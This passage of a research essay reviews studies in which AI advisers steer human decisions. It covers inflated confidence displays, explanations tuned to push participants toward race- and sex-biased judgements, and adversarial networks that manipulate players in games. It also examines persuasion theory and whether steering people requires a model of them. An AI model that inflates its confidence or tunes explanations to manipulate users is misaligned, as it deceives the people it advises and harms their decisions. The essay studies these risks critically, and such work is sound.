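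The researchers also solved a simplified case exactly. Their imaginary person adopts the advice if it is more than ten points surer than they are, and otherwise ignores it. If this person is 70% sure and the adviser is 75% sure, the advice has no effect, so the best display is just over 80%. But advice between 45% and 55% should stay as it is, because making it persuasive would do more harm than good. The ideal adviser here exaggerates only when persuading the person would help, and only as much as it has to. To do this, it needs to know how sure the person is, whereas the much cruder two-parameter rule ignores the person's confidence and treats all users alike.

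### Results in simulation and with people

The researchers first tested the rule on the response model. With advice that was 79% accurate, the model predicted that people's final accuracy would be 1.9 points higher with the modified display than with the original. When the researchers altered the data to make the advice 85% accurate, the predicted gain rose to 3.1 points, and at 75% it fell to 0.7. If that trend continued, the gain would disappear at about 72% or 73%, roughly people's unaided accuracy on the task they found easiest of the four. This is what one would expect from a rule that makes people follow advice more without making them better at judging it.

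For the main test, they recruited 50 new Americans per task and randomly assigned each to the original or the modified display. They dropped the random shifts, so everyone in a group saw identical advice. The advice was also more accurate than before on two tasks, and was right on 90% of the paintings and 87% of the cities. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), a news article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that accuracy improved by about 2 to 6 points depending on the task, and gives a 70% that became 80% as an example of the modified display. The paper's claim is slightly more cautious, with gains in accuracy and confidence on "nearly all tasks". The largest gains were on paintings and cities, as the simulation had predicted.

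Vodrahalli and colleagues then tested the rule they had fitted to American data, unchanged, on 50 people in the UK for each of two tasks. Final accuracy was 8.5 points higher with the modified display on the paintings and 1.7 points higher on the cities, or 5.2 points overall. Participants' confidence in the correct answer rose by about 0.15 on the slider's scale, where the distance from certainly wrong to certainly right is 2. In the pooled American and British data, the improvement was significant for accuracy ($p\approx0.009$) and highly significant for confidence.

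Each comparison had about 25 people in each group, and each person answered 32 questions. Even if all participants were equally skilled, chance alone would give the difference in accuracy a standard error of about two percentage points. The 1.7-point difference on the cities could therefore easily be due to chance, while the 8.5-point difference on the paintings probably isn't. The overall gain looks real, but its size is uncertain. The evidence that people became more confident is much stronger than the evidence that they became more accurate.

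The British result shows that the rule worked on new people, but they saw the same kinds of question, with advice from the same source, on the two tasks where that advice was best. The response model's predictions were also less accurate than the rule's success suggests. The model predicted that the modified display would raise activation by about 9 points, but the actual rise was 3.3 points on average among the Americans and 14.3 among the British. The rule still worked because it was simple enough to need only the direction of the change, which the model predicted correctly.

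### Whether pushing harder would have done as well

The most useful experiment for judging what the response model contributed is in an appendix to the paper. Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited another 100 Americans for the painting task and added two crude displays that did not vary with the adviser's confidence. One put the marker halfway between the middle of the slider and the end, equivalent to 75% confidence, and the other put it 95% of the way to the end.

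| Display | People | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% | 19.0 |
| Fitted rule | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% | 28.5 |
| Always 75% | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% | 26.5 |
| Always near the end | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 29.1 |

To adjust the gain for differences between the groups, the researchers sorted responses into 21 bins by the person's first position on the slider, calculated the gain in each bin and averaged across bins. This gives rare situations, such as being confidently wrong, the same weight as common ones, which is why the adjusted gains are so much larger than the raw ones.

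Always displaying near-certainty did as well as the fitted rule on both accuracy and the gain in confidence, and the constant 75% came close. Neither constant display needed data on how people respond. A designer only had to believe that the advice was better than the participants and that the participants were using it too little.

Vodrahalli and colleagues still prefer the fitted rule because it led more people to move the pointer (77% after adjustment, against 71% for the display near the end). But getting people to move the pointer is only a means to better decisions. In the unadjusted figures, the display near the end led fewer people to move it than the original advice (36% against 42%), but accuracy still rose. With about 25 people in each group, the data can't rank the three modified displays, though they do suggest that all three beat the original.

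The experiment shows that a designer who wants to influence people can do so by sounding sure, which was already known. That should worry critics in one respect, because if exaggeration works this well without a model of users, a manipulator has little need for one. It also undercuts the claim that a system that improves decisions this way must have learned something deep about its users. The response model did learn a fair amount about them, but the display rule used hardly any of it.

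The comparison may not hold for other tasks, because the researchers ran the crude displays only on the paintings, where the advice was best, and not on the sarcasm or census tasks. On a task where the advice is often wrong, a display that never sounds doubtful would lead people to make more mistakes, and a response model might help by indicating when to show less confidence. We can't tell from this study whether it would.

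### Why the advice was so easy to improve on

The advice was more accurate than the unaided participants on all four tasks, which favours any method that increases reliance. The size of this advantage depends on how often the advice is right when it and the person disagree. The last column below applies the earlier assumption that the person's and the adviser's errors are independent.

| Task | People alone | Advice | Advice right when the two disagree |
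|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 84% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 74% |
| Census | 70.1% | 78.1% | 60% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 57% |

On the paintings, a participant who always switched to the advice when they disagreed with it would have been right to do so about five times out of six. The real shares were probably somewhat higher, because advice pooled from human answers tends to be wrong on the questions that most people get wrong. At those odds, almost any push toward the advice improves decisions. On the last two tasks the odds were much closer to even, and the gains from pushing were smaller. The same push would have made decisions worse if the advice had been less accurate than the participants, and Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't test such a task.

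The pooled answers may have made the method look better in another way. When people disagree, the average of their slider positions falls near the middle, even if the majority is nearly always right, so it tends to be underconfident. The researchers found that the advice was roughly calibrated, with an average gap of about 7 points between confidence and accuracy, but they pooled the four tasks for this check. They also report that the average advice, counting wrong answers as negative, was similar across tasks, although it was right 90% of the time on the paintings and 78% on sarcasm. This suggests that the advice on the paintings was underconfident. If so, part of what looks like useful exaggeration was a correction, and some of the displayed figures may have been closer to the truth than the originals. Underconfidence would also help explain the large $\beta$, since advice near the middle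 of the slider may have been right much more than half the time.

Participants on the painting task may also have underestimated the adviser. The first-stage instructions put its accuracy at about 80%, and the description of the final experiment mentions no change except the removal of the random shifts. If the instructions stayed the same, these participants received advice that was 90% accurate while believing it was 80% accurate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, published in 2026, cites several experiments in which participants relied more on systems when researchers had described them as more accurate or when participants had seen that they were. Telling people "this adviser is right nine times out of ten" might therefore have produced some of the same gain honestly. The study has no group that was told this, so it can't show how much of the improvement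 required inflated figures.

Participants also did not find out during the experiment whether the advice on a given question had been right, so they could not notice that advice shown with 85% confidence was correct less than 85% of the time. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when people can learn this. Pooled answers are an imperfect stand-in for a trained classifier, because their confidence is low roughly where people are unsure, while a classifier can be confidently wrong on an image that any person finds easy.

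In the 2021 study, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy a series of skin lesions, with advice from an image classifier that was right 83% of the time. The dermatologists' accuracy rose from about 68% to 74%. They used the advice about 30% of the time, less often than lay participants did on any of the four other tasks, and more experienced dermatologists used it less. Like the lay participants, they were more likely to use the advice when it was more confident. That supports the two-stage account of how people respond, but the researchers didn't test modified confidence on the dermatologists, so the study doesn't show whether the display rule would have helped them.

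Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call their methods "not currently suitable for practical use", agree that the AI in their experiments can mislead the user, and say that they meant to show the importance of modelling people when designing AI for them. In their discussion, they argue more hopefully that the method could be deployed with an accurate enough model of human behaviour, and that a designer with a perfect model of an individual could correct for that person's biases exactly. Such a model is what would worry a critic, and the study offers little evidence on whether it can be built.

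### What later studies have found

The closest thing to a follow-up is by Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*. They didn't train a response model on their users. They took a standard curve from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh risks, which says that people treat a stated probability $p$ as if it were

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

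The curve uses $\gamma = 0.71$, a value that other researchers had estimated for Americans from an international survey. With this value, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. The display applies the curve in reverse so that what people perceive matches the calibrated figure.

In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Nizri and colleagues compared the corrected display with the raw output of a neural network, a calibrated version, and other controls. Calibrating the network made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed its predictions. In both experiments, adding the correction from prospect theory made decisions follow the predictions significantly more closely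 than calibration alone did. Participants' ratings of their trust in the system were no higher with the correction than without it.

This confirms part of the 2022 result with a more honest method, since the correction aims to make people perceive the true figure. It shows again that changing the display changes what people do, and that it can do so without affecting the trust they report. It does not confirm that people decide better, because the main measure was how closely decisions followed the predictions, right or wrong. As in the appendix on paintings, a ready-made rule worked without fitting a model to those users.

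*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that when an AI understated its confidence, its advice improved people's accuracy less, largely because they rejected more of it. That fits the idea that the original display in the 2022 study was lowering people's accuracy by sounding too unsure.

Another line of work adjusts the display to the user's own confidence, with small gains. In the card game with 703 players described earlier, adjusting the AI's figures by multicalibration raised the rate at which players made the best guess by about 2 points. The evidence for this gain was decisive when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. The conditions were less favourable than in the slider study. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* explains that players saw 21 cards from each pile, while the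 AI in effect had information about only 13. Players can't gain much by relying more on an adviser that knows less than they do, so a gain of 2 points here is arguably more impressive than a larger one on the paintings. Players' judgement also improved, since they kept more of their correct guesses and corrected slightly more of their wrong ones.

Researchers have since changed the response model more than the display rule. Amin and colleagues point out that an earlier model had people accept advice whenever their own confidence fell below a fixed threshold, whereas the evidence favours a probability of acceptance that depends on trust and on how the AI has behaved. The activation stage of the 2022 model already used a probability but did not account for the AI's past behaviour. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) models several forms of AI assistance in a single framework, treating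 each as something that changes how people weigh information, and the framework predicted real decisions better than the alternatives tested. This is a step towards a model that is general across channels of influence, since the slider model covered only one.

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* reuses 15,063 predictions from the slider data, made by 471 participants, to study how quickly a decision maker could learn the best way of using the advice. For a person with a given level of confidence, an answer should be more likely to be correct when the advice expresses more confidence in it. This mostly holds in these data, but in the census task more confident advice was not reliably better. The two-parameter rule keeps advice in its original order of confidence, so it can't fix this problem. On such a task, displaying more confidence may persuade people to follow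 the advice more often, but helping them judge it would require changing the order first.

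## One model of human responses, helpful and harmful goals

Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their two-parameter display rule to bring people's answers closer to the truth, but they could have used the same response model for a different target. A small calculation shows how little else changes when the target changes.

### Working back from a belief to a display

Take again a reader who flattens probabilities with a slope of 0.6 in log-odds. On seeing a displayed probability $d$, this reader believes

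$$f(d)=\frac{d^{0.6}}{d^{0.6}+(1-d)^{0.6}}.$$

A system that knows this curve can run it backwards. To make the reader believe $b$, it displays

$$f^{-1}(b)=\frac{b^{1/0.6}}{b^{1/0.6}+(1-b)^{1/0.6}}.$$

Advice that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Raising 4 to the power 1/0.6 gives about 10, so the system displays odds of 10 to 1, or 91%, and the reader believes 80%. The same formula works for any other belief:

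| How often the advice is right | Belief the system aims for | Figure the system displays |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 91% |
| 55% | 95% | 99.3% |
| 80% | 55% | 58% |

The first display leaves the reader correctly informed. The second makes them nearly certain of advice that is little better than chance, and the third makes them doubt advice they should follow. All three rows depend on the same fact about the reader, the number 0.6.

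The third column is calculated without using the first. Only an honest system needs to know how often the advice is right, because it has to set the belief equal to that figure. A dishonest system can aim for a belief of 95% on every question without knowing anything about the questions.

Suppose this reader has the same payoffs as the user in Bansal and colleagues' model, who never errs alone and accepts advice that seems at least 75% likely to be right. If the system displays an uncorrected 80%, the reader takes it for 70%, solves the task alone and gets 0.50. Displaying 91% instead leads the reader to accept the advice, for an expected payoff of 0.60. Displaying 99.3% for advice that is right 55% of the time leads the reader to accept it and expect only 0.10, instead of the 0.50 from working alone. Displaying 58% for good advice leaves the reader with 0.50, the same as the uncorrected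 80%, so for this reader failing to correct the display does as much damage as deliberately understating good advice.

Even if the designer discards the response curve, someone could mislead users with only the honest display rule, the function that turns 80% into 91%. Given a false estimate of 95%, the rule displays 99.3%. A system trained end to end may have no component that predicts responses, but that doesn't prevent this misuse, because the display rule is the inverse of the response curve.

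The calculation assumes that the curve holds at every displayed confidence level. If the AI's own confidence never exceeds 90%, the honest rule never displays more than 97.5%, so nobody has observed how this reader responds to 99.3%, which they might find absurd. A harmful target can therefore lead a system to display confidence levels for which it has no data on the reader's response.

### When the honest figure is best

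A reader with a slope of 1 believes whatever figure the system displays, so the system has nothing to correct for. If this reader also has the same goal as the system, the best figure to display is the system's true estimate, and the system needs no model of the reader. The reader picks the action with the highest expected payoff given their belief, and if that belief equals the true probability, the action is also the best one for the system. Any other figure leads the reader to the same action or to one that is worse on average.

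The system doesn't need information about the reader's stakes either. Suppose one dermatologist orders a biopsy when the chance of malignancy is at least 5%, and another, whose patients heal badly, only when it is at least 20%. If the system displays 10%, the first orders a biopsy and the second waits, and each has chosen well for their patients. A system that displayed some other figure would need both thresholds to guarantee that it did no harm. This result assumes that the dermatologists have no evidence of their own. If they do, a figure that is calibrated only on average can still mislead them, as in the earlier example of the two hundred scans.

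*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the general theory. In its model, a sender chooses what information to gather and must report the result truthfully. A receiver who knows the sender's motives then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender does best by revealing everything whenever the sender's payoff is convex (curves upwards) in the receiver's belief. The payoff always has this shape when both parties want the same thing, because the payoff from each action is a straight line in the receiver's belief and the receiver always picks the action whose line is highest.

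Their main example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts and convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An implicated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way and is still right to convict.

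The judge reaches 70 correct verdicts out of a hundred, the same as with no investigation, so all the benefit goes to the prosecutor. To design the investigation, the prosecutor had to know what the judge believed beforehand and how sure the judge had to be to convict. That is a response model, though it comes from assuming a rational judge, not from data on how judges behave. A prosecutor who wanted correct verdicts would need neither fact and could just find out as much as possible.

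Full disclosure can be an adviser's best strategy even when its goals only partly match those of the person it advises. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist decides what study to commission for a politician who wants the socially best policy. The lobbyist's ideal is a weighted average of that policy and a fixed extreme one. If the socially best policy has more than half the weight, the lobbyist does best to commission a study that reveals everything, and if it has less than half, to commission none. This holds however extreme the other policy is. The lobbyist in the example never gains from a slanted study, yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that this may be because the audience isn't fully rational, because lobbyists can distort results afterwards, or because real payoffs differ from those in the example.

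In this model, a receiver is never worse off on average for having listened, since a rational person could always ignore the information. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms people in the real world, limited rationality may be the reason. The receiver's protection depends on the rule against distorting results, which a system breaks when it displays 99.3% for advice that is right 55% of the time. A rational reader who knew the display rule could still work out what the figure implied about the advice's accuracy, but users normally see only the figure.

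### When the reader misjudges the evidence

In de Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, the sender is still rational and truthful but the receiver makes mistakes about probability. Their method works whenever a single function $D$ turns the correct belief $\nu$ into the receiver's actual belief $D(\nu)$. Many of the errors economists have described fit this form. One is Grether's model from 1980, in which the odds a person believes are

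$$(\text{prior odds})^{m}\times(\text{strength of the evidence})^{k}.$$

Strength here means how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The formula is Bayes' rule when $m=k=1$. With even prior odds and $k=0.6$, it describes the reader above, who believes 70% when the evidence supports 80%.

Let $\hat a(D(\nu))$ be the action the receiver takes on the distorted belief, and let $v(a,\omega)$ be what the sender gets from action $a$ when the truth is $\omega$. If the correct belief is $\nu$, the sender can expect

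$$\sum_\omega \nu(\omega)\,v\big(\hat a(D(\nu)),\omega\big),$$

and the sender chooses the evidence that makes the average of this as high as possible. The receiver's errors enter only through $D$ and the sender's wishes only through $v$. De Clippel and Zhang's introduction has an example of each kind of sender. A well-meaning doctor chooses tests for a patient who reacts too little to bad news, and a prosecutor seeks convictions from a judge who pays too little attention to how common guilt is. The same method solves both problems.

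A receiver who makes mistakes is not necessarily easier to exploit. Suppose the prosecutor faces judges with $m=1$ and different values of $k$, and chooses the best investigation for each. These figures, calculated for illustration, are per hundred defendants:

| Judge's reaction to evidence ($k$) | Innocent defendants implicated | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17 | 47 | 83 |
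| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 70 | 60 |

The judge who reacts too little to evidence needs stronger evidence to convict, so the prosecutor can't implicate as many innocent people, and this judge is right more often than the rational judge. The judge who reacts too much would do better to ignore the prosecutor and acquit everyone. De Clippel and Zhang similarly find that when a firm controls what customers learn about a product, a customer with a moderate bias against the product can end up better off than a rational one.

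A prosecutor has to look for stronger evidence to persuade someone who underreacts to it, but an AI adviser that can display any number only has to show a higher one. Underreacting therefore doesn't protect a reader from the adviser in this way.

De Clippel and Zhang also ask whether some people are easier to steer than others. No receiver is better for a sender than one who adopts any suggested belief, and none is worse than one who never changes their mind. Between these extremes, there is no general ranking. De Clippel and Zhang consider distortions that always turn different correct beliefs into different distorted ones, and prove that no such distortion is better for the sender than another across all possible goals. A ranking is possible for some narrower sets of goals. For instance, if the sender cares only about what the receiver does, whatever the truth, then receivers who cling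 more to their prior belief are harder to steer.

This complicates the idea that a system could learn how credulous someone is and use that knowledge for any purpose. The system can learn the person's distortion, but whether that distortion makes them easy to exploit depends on what someone wants from them.

The method also works for a sender who knows only how common different distortions are, which is roughly the position of an adviser with a new user. A later paper, *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025), shows that releasing information in stages never helps a sender against a rational receiver, but often helps against one who misjudges evidence. An adviser that can choose what to reveal first may therefore have more influence than one that shows a single figure.

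### Explanations tuned towards bias and towards accuracy

In the theory, the sender already knows how the receiver reacts. Li and Yin tested whether a model of human responses, learned from ordinary data and often wrong, could serve both helpful and harmful goals. They kept the AI's recommendation the same and changed the explanation shown with it. The explanation scored how much each feature of a case, such as a person's occupation, counted for or against the recommendation. LIME and SHAP, two standard methods, calculate such scores from the AI model.

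Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a piece of text was politically biased or toxic. Each participant did five practice cases with the correct answers revealed, then made 15 decisions on one task, each with an AI recommendation and explanation. The counts below are numbers of participants.

| | Income | Reoffending | Biased text | Toxic text |
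|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 76% | 62% | 79% | 86% |
| Provided data for the response model | 78 | 80 | 72 | 42 |
| Response model's accuracy | 74% | 79% | 65% | 76% |
| Saw SHAP explanations | 86 | 89 | 60 | 88 |
| Saw LIME explanations | 65 | 71 | 59 | 85 |
| Saw explanations tuned towards bias | 82 | 92 | 71 | 65 |
| Saw explanations tuned towards accuracy | 77 | 84 | 69 | 46 |

Each participant made 15 decisions, so the response models learned from 630 to 1,200 decisions per task. In the first stage, the researchers randomly hid or amplified some scores in the explanations that some participants saw. This gave the models data on how people reacted to different explanations, as the random shifts did in the slider study. Each model predicted the final decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. Because participants gave no initial answer, the models could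 not separate people's own mistakes on the task from their deference to the AI. Li and Yin call the models' accuracy reasonable, but they don't compare it with always predicting that people agree with the AI, which might also be accurate.

For the harmful test, Li and Yin chose a biased decision for each case. On the income task, it was "high" for men and "low" for women. On the reoffending task, it was "will reoffend" for Black defendants and "won't" for white ones. On the political bias task, it was "biased" for texts that leaned Democratic and "unbiased" for texts that leaned Republican. On the toxicity task, it was "toxic" for texts targeting white people and "not toxic" for texts targeting Black people. They then searched for the explanation that the response model rated most likely to produce the chosen decision, provided it still supported the AI's recommendation overall. The search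 did not use the AI model, so the explanation did not show how the AI had reached its recommendation.

The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between the two groups in false positives (such as wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend) and the gap in false negatives. On income and reoffending, people who saw the tuned explanations had a significantly larger gap in false positives than people who saw LIME or SHAP explanations ($p<0.05$). The same difference was marginally significant on toxic text ($p<0.1$). On biased text, the significant difference was in false negatives ($p<0.01$). Three of the eight combinations of task and measure were significant at the 0.05 level, which is more than chance would normally produce, but the effect was far from uniform.

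For the helpful test, Li and Yin kept the response models but changed the target to the answer from a statistical method that combines people's unaided judgements with the AI's. This combined answer was generally more accurate than either alone. People who saw the resulting explanations made significantly more accurate decisions on the income, reoffending and biased-text tasks. Accuracy did not change significantly on the toxic-text task, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

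The models therefore worked both for helping people and for biasing them on the same three tasks. The response model was least accurate on one of these, biased text, so a rather poor predictor of individual decisions can be good enough to steer a group. As in the table of displayed figures, the helpful use needed more information. Li and Yin had to estimate the correct answer to help people, but to bias them they needed to know only a person's sex or race, or whom a text favoured or attacked.

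The study supports one step of the argument, that a system's knowledge of people remains usable when its goal changes. It doesn't show that a system rewarded for good decisions would acquire this knowledge on its own, because the researchers deliberately built the response model. They also didn't test a crude manipulation, such as an explanation that makes every feature look decisive, so it's unclear how much of the effect depended on modelling people.

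Participants also rated the explanations on a five-point scale for usefulness, transparency, comprehensibility, satisfaction and how well they matched the participant's own reasoning, and rated their trust in the AI. The ratings did not differ significantly between tuned and ordinary explanations, whether the tuning was harmful or helpful. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong.

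Ratings test that only indirectly. The researchers did not ask participants whether an explanation looked wrong, and each participant saw only one kind, so they had nothing to compare it with. Someone can find an explanation odd and still give it a middling score for usefulness. With 46 to 92 people in a group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. A direct test would show people genuine and tuned explanations and ask them to pick out the tuned ones. Still, the results show that a designer who relied on user ratings to catch this sort of manipulation would probably have missed it.

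Li and Yin conclude that records of how people respond to AI need protection because anyone who obtains them can train a model of those responses. A company that collects these records for a helpful purpose already has most of what it needs to build a model for a harmful one.

### A selfish and a fair partner in the same game

The clearest case of one model serving two goals comes from a study unrelated to advice. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, looked for weaknesses in how people learn from rewards and make choices. They first trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of earlier events, to predict what people would do next in a simple game. Then they froze the network and trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against the network many times, because training it directly on people would have taken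 far too many games. Finally, new participants played against the adversary.

In the first game, people repeatedly chose one of two squares, sometimes earning a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward, trying to make people prefer one of them. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. The network learned from 484 people's choices in an earlier study. Against 157 new people, the adversary got its preferred square chosen 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. It mostly assigned the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that square, for instance once they had settled on the preferred one.

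The second game tested self-control. Over 350 trials, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols. The network learned from 770 people, and 139 others then made 11.7 errors on average against the adversary, compared with 9.5 when the symbols came in random order.

Both of these adversaries worked against the player. Dezfouli and colleagues tested two goals only in the third game. In each of its ten rounds, the participant received 20 units and could invest some of them with a partner. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to pay back. The researchers trained one network on data from 232 people whose partner repaid at random. They then used that same network to train two partners, a selfish one to earn as much as it could and a fair one to make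 the two players' total earnings equal.

The selfish partner earned significantly more than the random or fair partner when playing against 209 new participants. The fair partner left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two did when playing against another 155. Changing the goal required a second round of computation but no more data from people.

Both partners made large repayments early on to win trust, so someone watching only the first few rounds would have found it hard to tell them apart. The selfish partner then cut its repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round, while the fair partner's repayments became proportional to the investment. The fair partner had its own reason to encourage investment. If a participant invests fewer than 5 of the 20 units, the partner can't earn as much as the participant even by keeping everything. If the participant invests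 10, the partner can return a third of the tripled sum and both end the round with 20.

The fair partner steered people towards equal earnings, which is a more benign aim than the selfish one but isn't quite the same as helping, since the investors might not have chosen it. The players also weren't credulous in the sense at issue here, because no one was advising them. They learned from real rewards or repayments, and the adversary controlled which ones they received. The trust game therefore supports the claim that a model of people can be separated from the goal, but it provides little evidence about how people respond to displayed confidence.

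*Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* describes small networks, with only three units for the trust game, eight for the self-control game and ten for the squares game. A model can be useful for opposite goals without being a rich account of human psychology. Each network was also specific to its game and to the kind of player it had learned from. To test whether the kind of player mattered, the researchers trained another adversary against a simple learning algorithm instead of people. The algorithm chose that adversary's preferred square 73% of the time, but the network trained on people chose it only 58% of the time. The adversary designed for people got its preferred square chosen 55% of the time against the algorithm.

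Dezfouli and colleagues are aware of the problem raised above by the 99.3% display, that an adversary may lead people into situations that never arose in ordinary play, where the network's predictions are poor. They kept the networks small partly to limit this. Adversaries did somewhat worse against people than in simulation (70% compared with 76% for the squares), but they think differences between the groups of participants may explain part of the gap.

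In a press release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked, Dezfouli said that the work was theoretical but its implications were "potentially quite staggering". The measured effects are more modest, particularly in the self-control game, where the adversary caused about two extra errors in 350 trials.

A later paper, *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, ICML 2026), probably reanalyses the same data, since it covers the game with two options and the self-control game and uses a smaller version of the same type of network. The networks have only four units, few enough for the researchers to map their behaviour. The researchers looked at where a person's preference would eventually settle if the same event kept happening. When the event was choosing one option and getting nothing, the preference settled at −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under an adversary.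 If these are log-odds of choosing that option again, the chance rises from 44% to 75%, so people come to favour an option that gives them nothing. The analysis left out the trust game, so it doesn't bear on the selfish and fair partners.

George and colleagues conclude that adversaries reshape how people respond in general, rather than working choice by choice. If so, the way people respond changes during the manipulation, and a model fitted beforehand will gradually become outdated. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries succeeded anyway, so the change over a hundred or so choices was evidently too small to defeat them. It might matter more over months of use.

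In the analysis, people's responses in ordinary play also predicted how far an adversary could shift them, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% who resisted had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start. Almost two thirds of the variation remains unexplained, and part of the correlation may be an artefact. If susceptibility is measured as the change from a person's starting point, anyone whose starting point the network estimated too low will appear to have moved further.

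If the prediction holds up, an ordinary record of someone's choices could be used to estimate how easy they are to steer before anyone tries. Language models that learn to target vulnerable users raise the same concern. George and colleagues propose using the method to protect users. An auditor would fit one of these small networks to each user's records and flag users whose responses drift outside the normal range, as a sign that a platform may be using rewards to manipulate them. The auditor would need the same detailed records of people's behaviour that Li and Yin want to keep from people who would misuse them.

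## Whether steering people requires a model of them

The second step of the argument is that a system must predict people's responses to score well. The experiment on paintings counts against this, because a display that always looked nearly certain did as well as the rule that Vodrahalli and colleagues had fitted with their response model. But a crude method that works on one task doesn't show that advisers with harder tasks could do without predictions. Several theorems since 1970 give conditions under which a successful agent must contain a model of whatever it acts on, though they differ in what they count as a model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and that even a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can be seen as implicitly containing one.

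### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) announced a proof that any regulator that works as well as possible, and is no more complex than that requires, must be isomorphic with what it regulates, meaning that the two share a structure. They concluded that making a model is necessary, not just one way to design a regulator. The standard illustration, used in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, is a thermostat responding to changes in outside temperature.

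Conant and Ashby proved something more modest. In their setup, a regulator observes a disturbance and acts, and the disturbance and the action together determine the outcome. The regulator succeeds if outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy. If it sometimes responds to the same disturbance with different actions that lead to different outcomes, outcomes would vary less if it always chose the action with the more common outcome. So an optimal regulator always produces the same outcome from the same disturbance, and the simplest optimal regulators also always use the same action. Conant and Ashby count this fixed pairing of disturbances with actions as a model.

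For an adviser, the disturbance could be the kind of user it encounters. Suppose half of users take displayed probabilities literally and half flatten them with the slope of 0.6 used earlier. An adviser that displays 80% to the first group and 91% to the second leaves everyone believing 80%, so the outcome never varies. Its "model" of people is a table with two rows, which doesn't include what either group would believe on seeing 85%. If all users flattened probabilities, the table would shrink to one instruction, to display 91%, and would still count as a model. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the outcome is good, so an adviser that leaves every user convinced of the same falsehood regulates as well as one that leaves every user correctly informed.

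Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggested that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics. He considers its claim false if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the regulator's policy could be a constant that assigns the same action to every state. The constant display that did so well on the paintings is such a policy. For advice, the theorem implies only that the simplest of the best advisers treats each kind of user in one fixed way, which is far from the claim in step 2.

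### Goals with many steps

Richens and his co-authors proved a stronger result with a stricter definition of a world model. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to each possible next state with some probability. A world model is an approximation of these transition probabilities, so a world model of a person is a response model. In the mole example, the state could be the dermatologist's current verdict, the action is the figure that the system displays, and one transition probability is the chance that the dermatologist switches to "malignant" on seeing 90%.

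The result also depends on what the agent can achieve. A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine simple ones in a fixed order, and the depth $n$ is the number of simple goals in the sequence. For example, a robot that must carry out twelve repair operations in sequence has a goal of depth 12. Goals can also allow alternatives, such as repairing the machine or fetching an engineer. The failure rate $\delta$ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta=0.1$ achieves it at least 54% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent stays within this failure rate for every goal up to depth $n$.

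Under these conditions, the agent's choices alone determine an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

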